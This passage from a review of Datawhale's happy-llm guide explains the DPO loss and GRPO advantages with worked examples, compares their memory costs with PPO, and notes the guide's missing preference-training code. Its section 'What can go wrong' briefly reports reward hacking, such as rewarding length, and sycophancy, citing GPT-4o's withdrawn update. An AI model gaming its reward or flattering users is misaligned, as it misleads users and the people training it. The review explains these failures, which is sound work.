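r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impossible to compute in practice because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

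loss = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

Suppose the reference model gives both replies a log probability of −42. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After some training, the new model gives the chosen reply −40 and the rejected one −45. The log ratios are +2 and −3, a difference of 5, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

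The loss would be the same at −44 and −49, although the chosen reply would then be less likely than before training. DPO rewards only a wider gap, which training can produce by making both replies less likely. It also learns from a fixed set of replies, whereas PPO gets a score for whatever the actor currently writes. *本章小结* ("Chapter summary"), from a Chinese guide to the workings of language models, calls DPO a rewriting of the RLHF objective, on the condition that standard assumptions hold. With 7-billion-parameter models, DPO needs about 126 GB by the same count as above, half as much as PPO. Calling DPO a "substitute" is fair if the reader knows about these differences.

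### Is PPO the best algorithm for RLHF?

In version 1.0, Datawhale says so on the grounds that PPO is mature and needs fairly few resources. The second reason is odd, since Datawhale then gives the 240 GB figure and calls RLHF a stage with a very high barrier to entry.

A cheaper algorithm was already well known in June 2025. DeepSeek had published group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 and used it to train DeepSeek-R1, which happy-llm's own preface names as the leading example of a reasoning model. GRPO has no critic. The actor writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its score relative to the group:

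Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Four replies that score 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dropping the critic cuts the memory for 7-billion-parameter models from 252 GB to 140 GB, but the actor must write more replies per prompt. Every token in a reply also gets the same advantage, even those in the bad steps of a good answer. If all the replies to a prompt score the same, the actor learns nothing from that prompt.

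*本章小结* lists several newer methods, including two variants of GRPO from 2025. DAPO discards prompts on which every reply is right or every reply is wrong. GSPO applies the clipping to the probability of a whole reply instead of to each token. Much of this work is for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For these tasks, as RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning Motivation & Math* explains, a verification function replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithms stay the same.

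Datawhale's claim reasonably describes 2022 and 2023, when InstructGPT was the model to copy, but it was out of date by the time version 1.0 appeared. PPO still makes sense for someone who has a reward model and the hardware and wants feedback on individual tokens, but most readers of happy-llm would do better to start with DPO or GRPO.

### What can go wrong

Chapter 4 doesn't discuss the limits of RLHF. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training can find replies that score highly without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. Datawhale's draft shows how this could start. In both of its sample comparisons, the preferred answer is the longer of two definitions of a Python term, and a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward length. People's judgements can also be flawed. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial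 Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that participants rated replies that flattered them as higher in quality. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to agree with users, and partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Manning's *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, stresses that the results depend heavily on the data and the design of the reward. Happy-llm's readers would not learn this from its section, which is mostly about the algorithm.

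### The missing code

Chapter 4 ends with a promise to implement pretraining, SFT and RLHF in turn. But in version 1.0 Datawhale lists no preference training for the practical chapters, and the later English introduction doesn't list any either. An edition that Datawhale adapted for AMD graphics cards has a section 6.4 on preference alignment, labelled as under construction, but that edition's training scripts cover only pretraining and SFT.

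The draft of section 6.4 is mostly background. Datawhale begins with the psychologists Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner and their work on animal learning, defines terms such as state, action and policy, and explains how to collect comparisons. It then introduces TRL, a software library for this kind of training, but the draft breaks off after one paragraph on it. The draft contains no training code and no mention of PPO or DPO. Its last heading is numbered 7.2.2, so the text was probably written for a different chapter. None of tiny-universe's seven modules is about preference training.

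MiniMind, another Chinese project for training a small model from scratch, shows that the missing part can be done. According to *minimind-3* (2026), it includes code for DPO, PPO and GRPO as well as pretraining and SFT, and implements the main algorithms without outside training frameworks. Its standard model, released in April 2026, has 64 million parameters, fewer than the 82.6 million of happy-llm's chapter 5 model. By the count used above, DPO on the chapter 5 model would need about 1.5 GB for the two models and the training state, which fits on almost any modern graphics card.

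Wang Shi, Zi Kangli and Liu Yu (王石, 资康莉, 刘瑜, *MiniMind*, 2026) use the MiniMind project for the practical part of a university course on language processing. Their exercise focuses on data flow, the main losses and running the code, and covers little of the mathematics of attention, which is happy-llm's strength. A reader who has finished happy-llm's chapter 5 could go on to MiniMind's DPO code without much new theory, and would probably learn more about RLHF from it than from rereading chapter 4.
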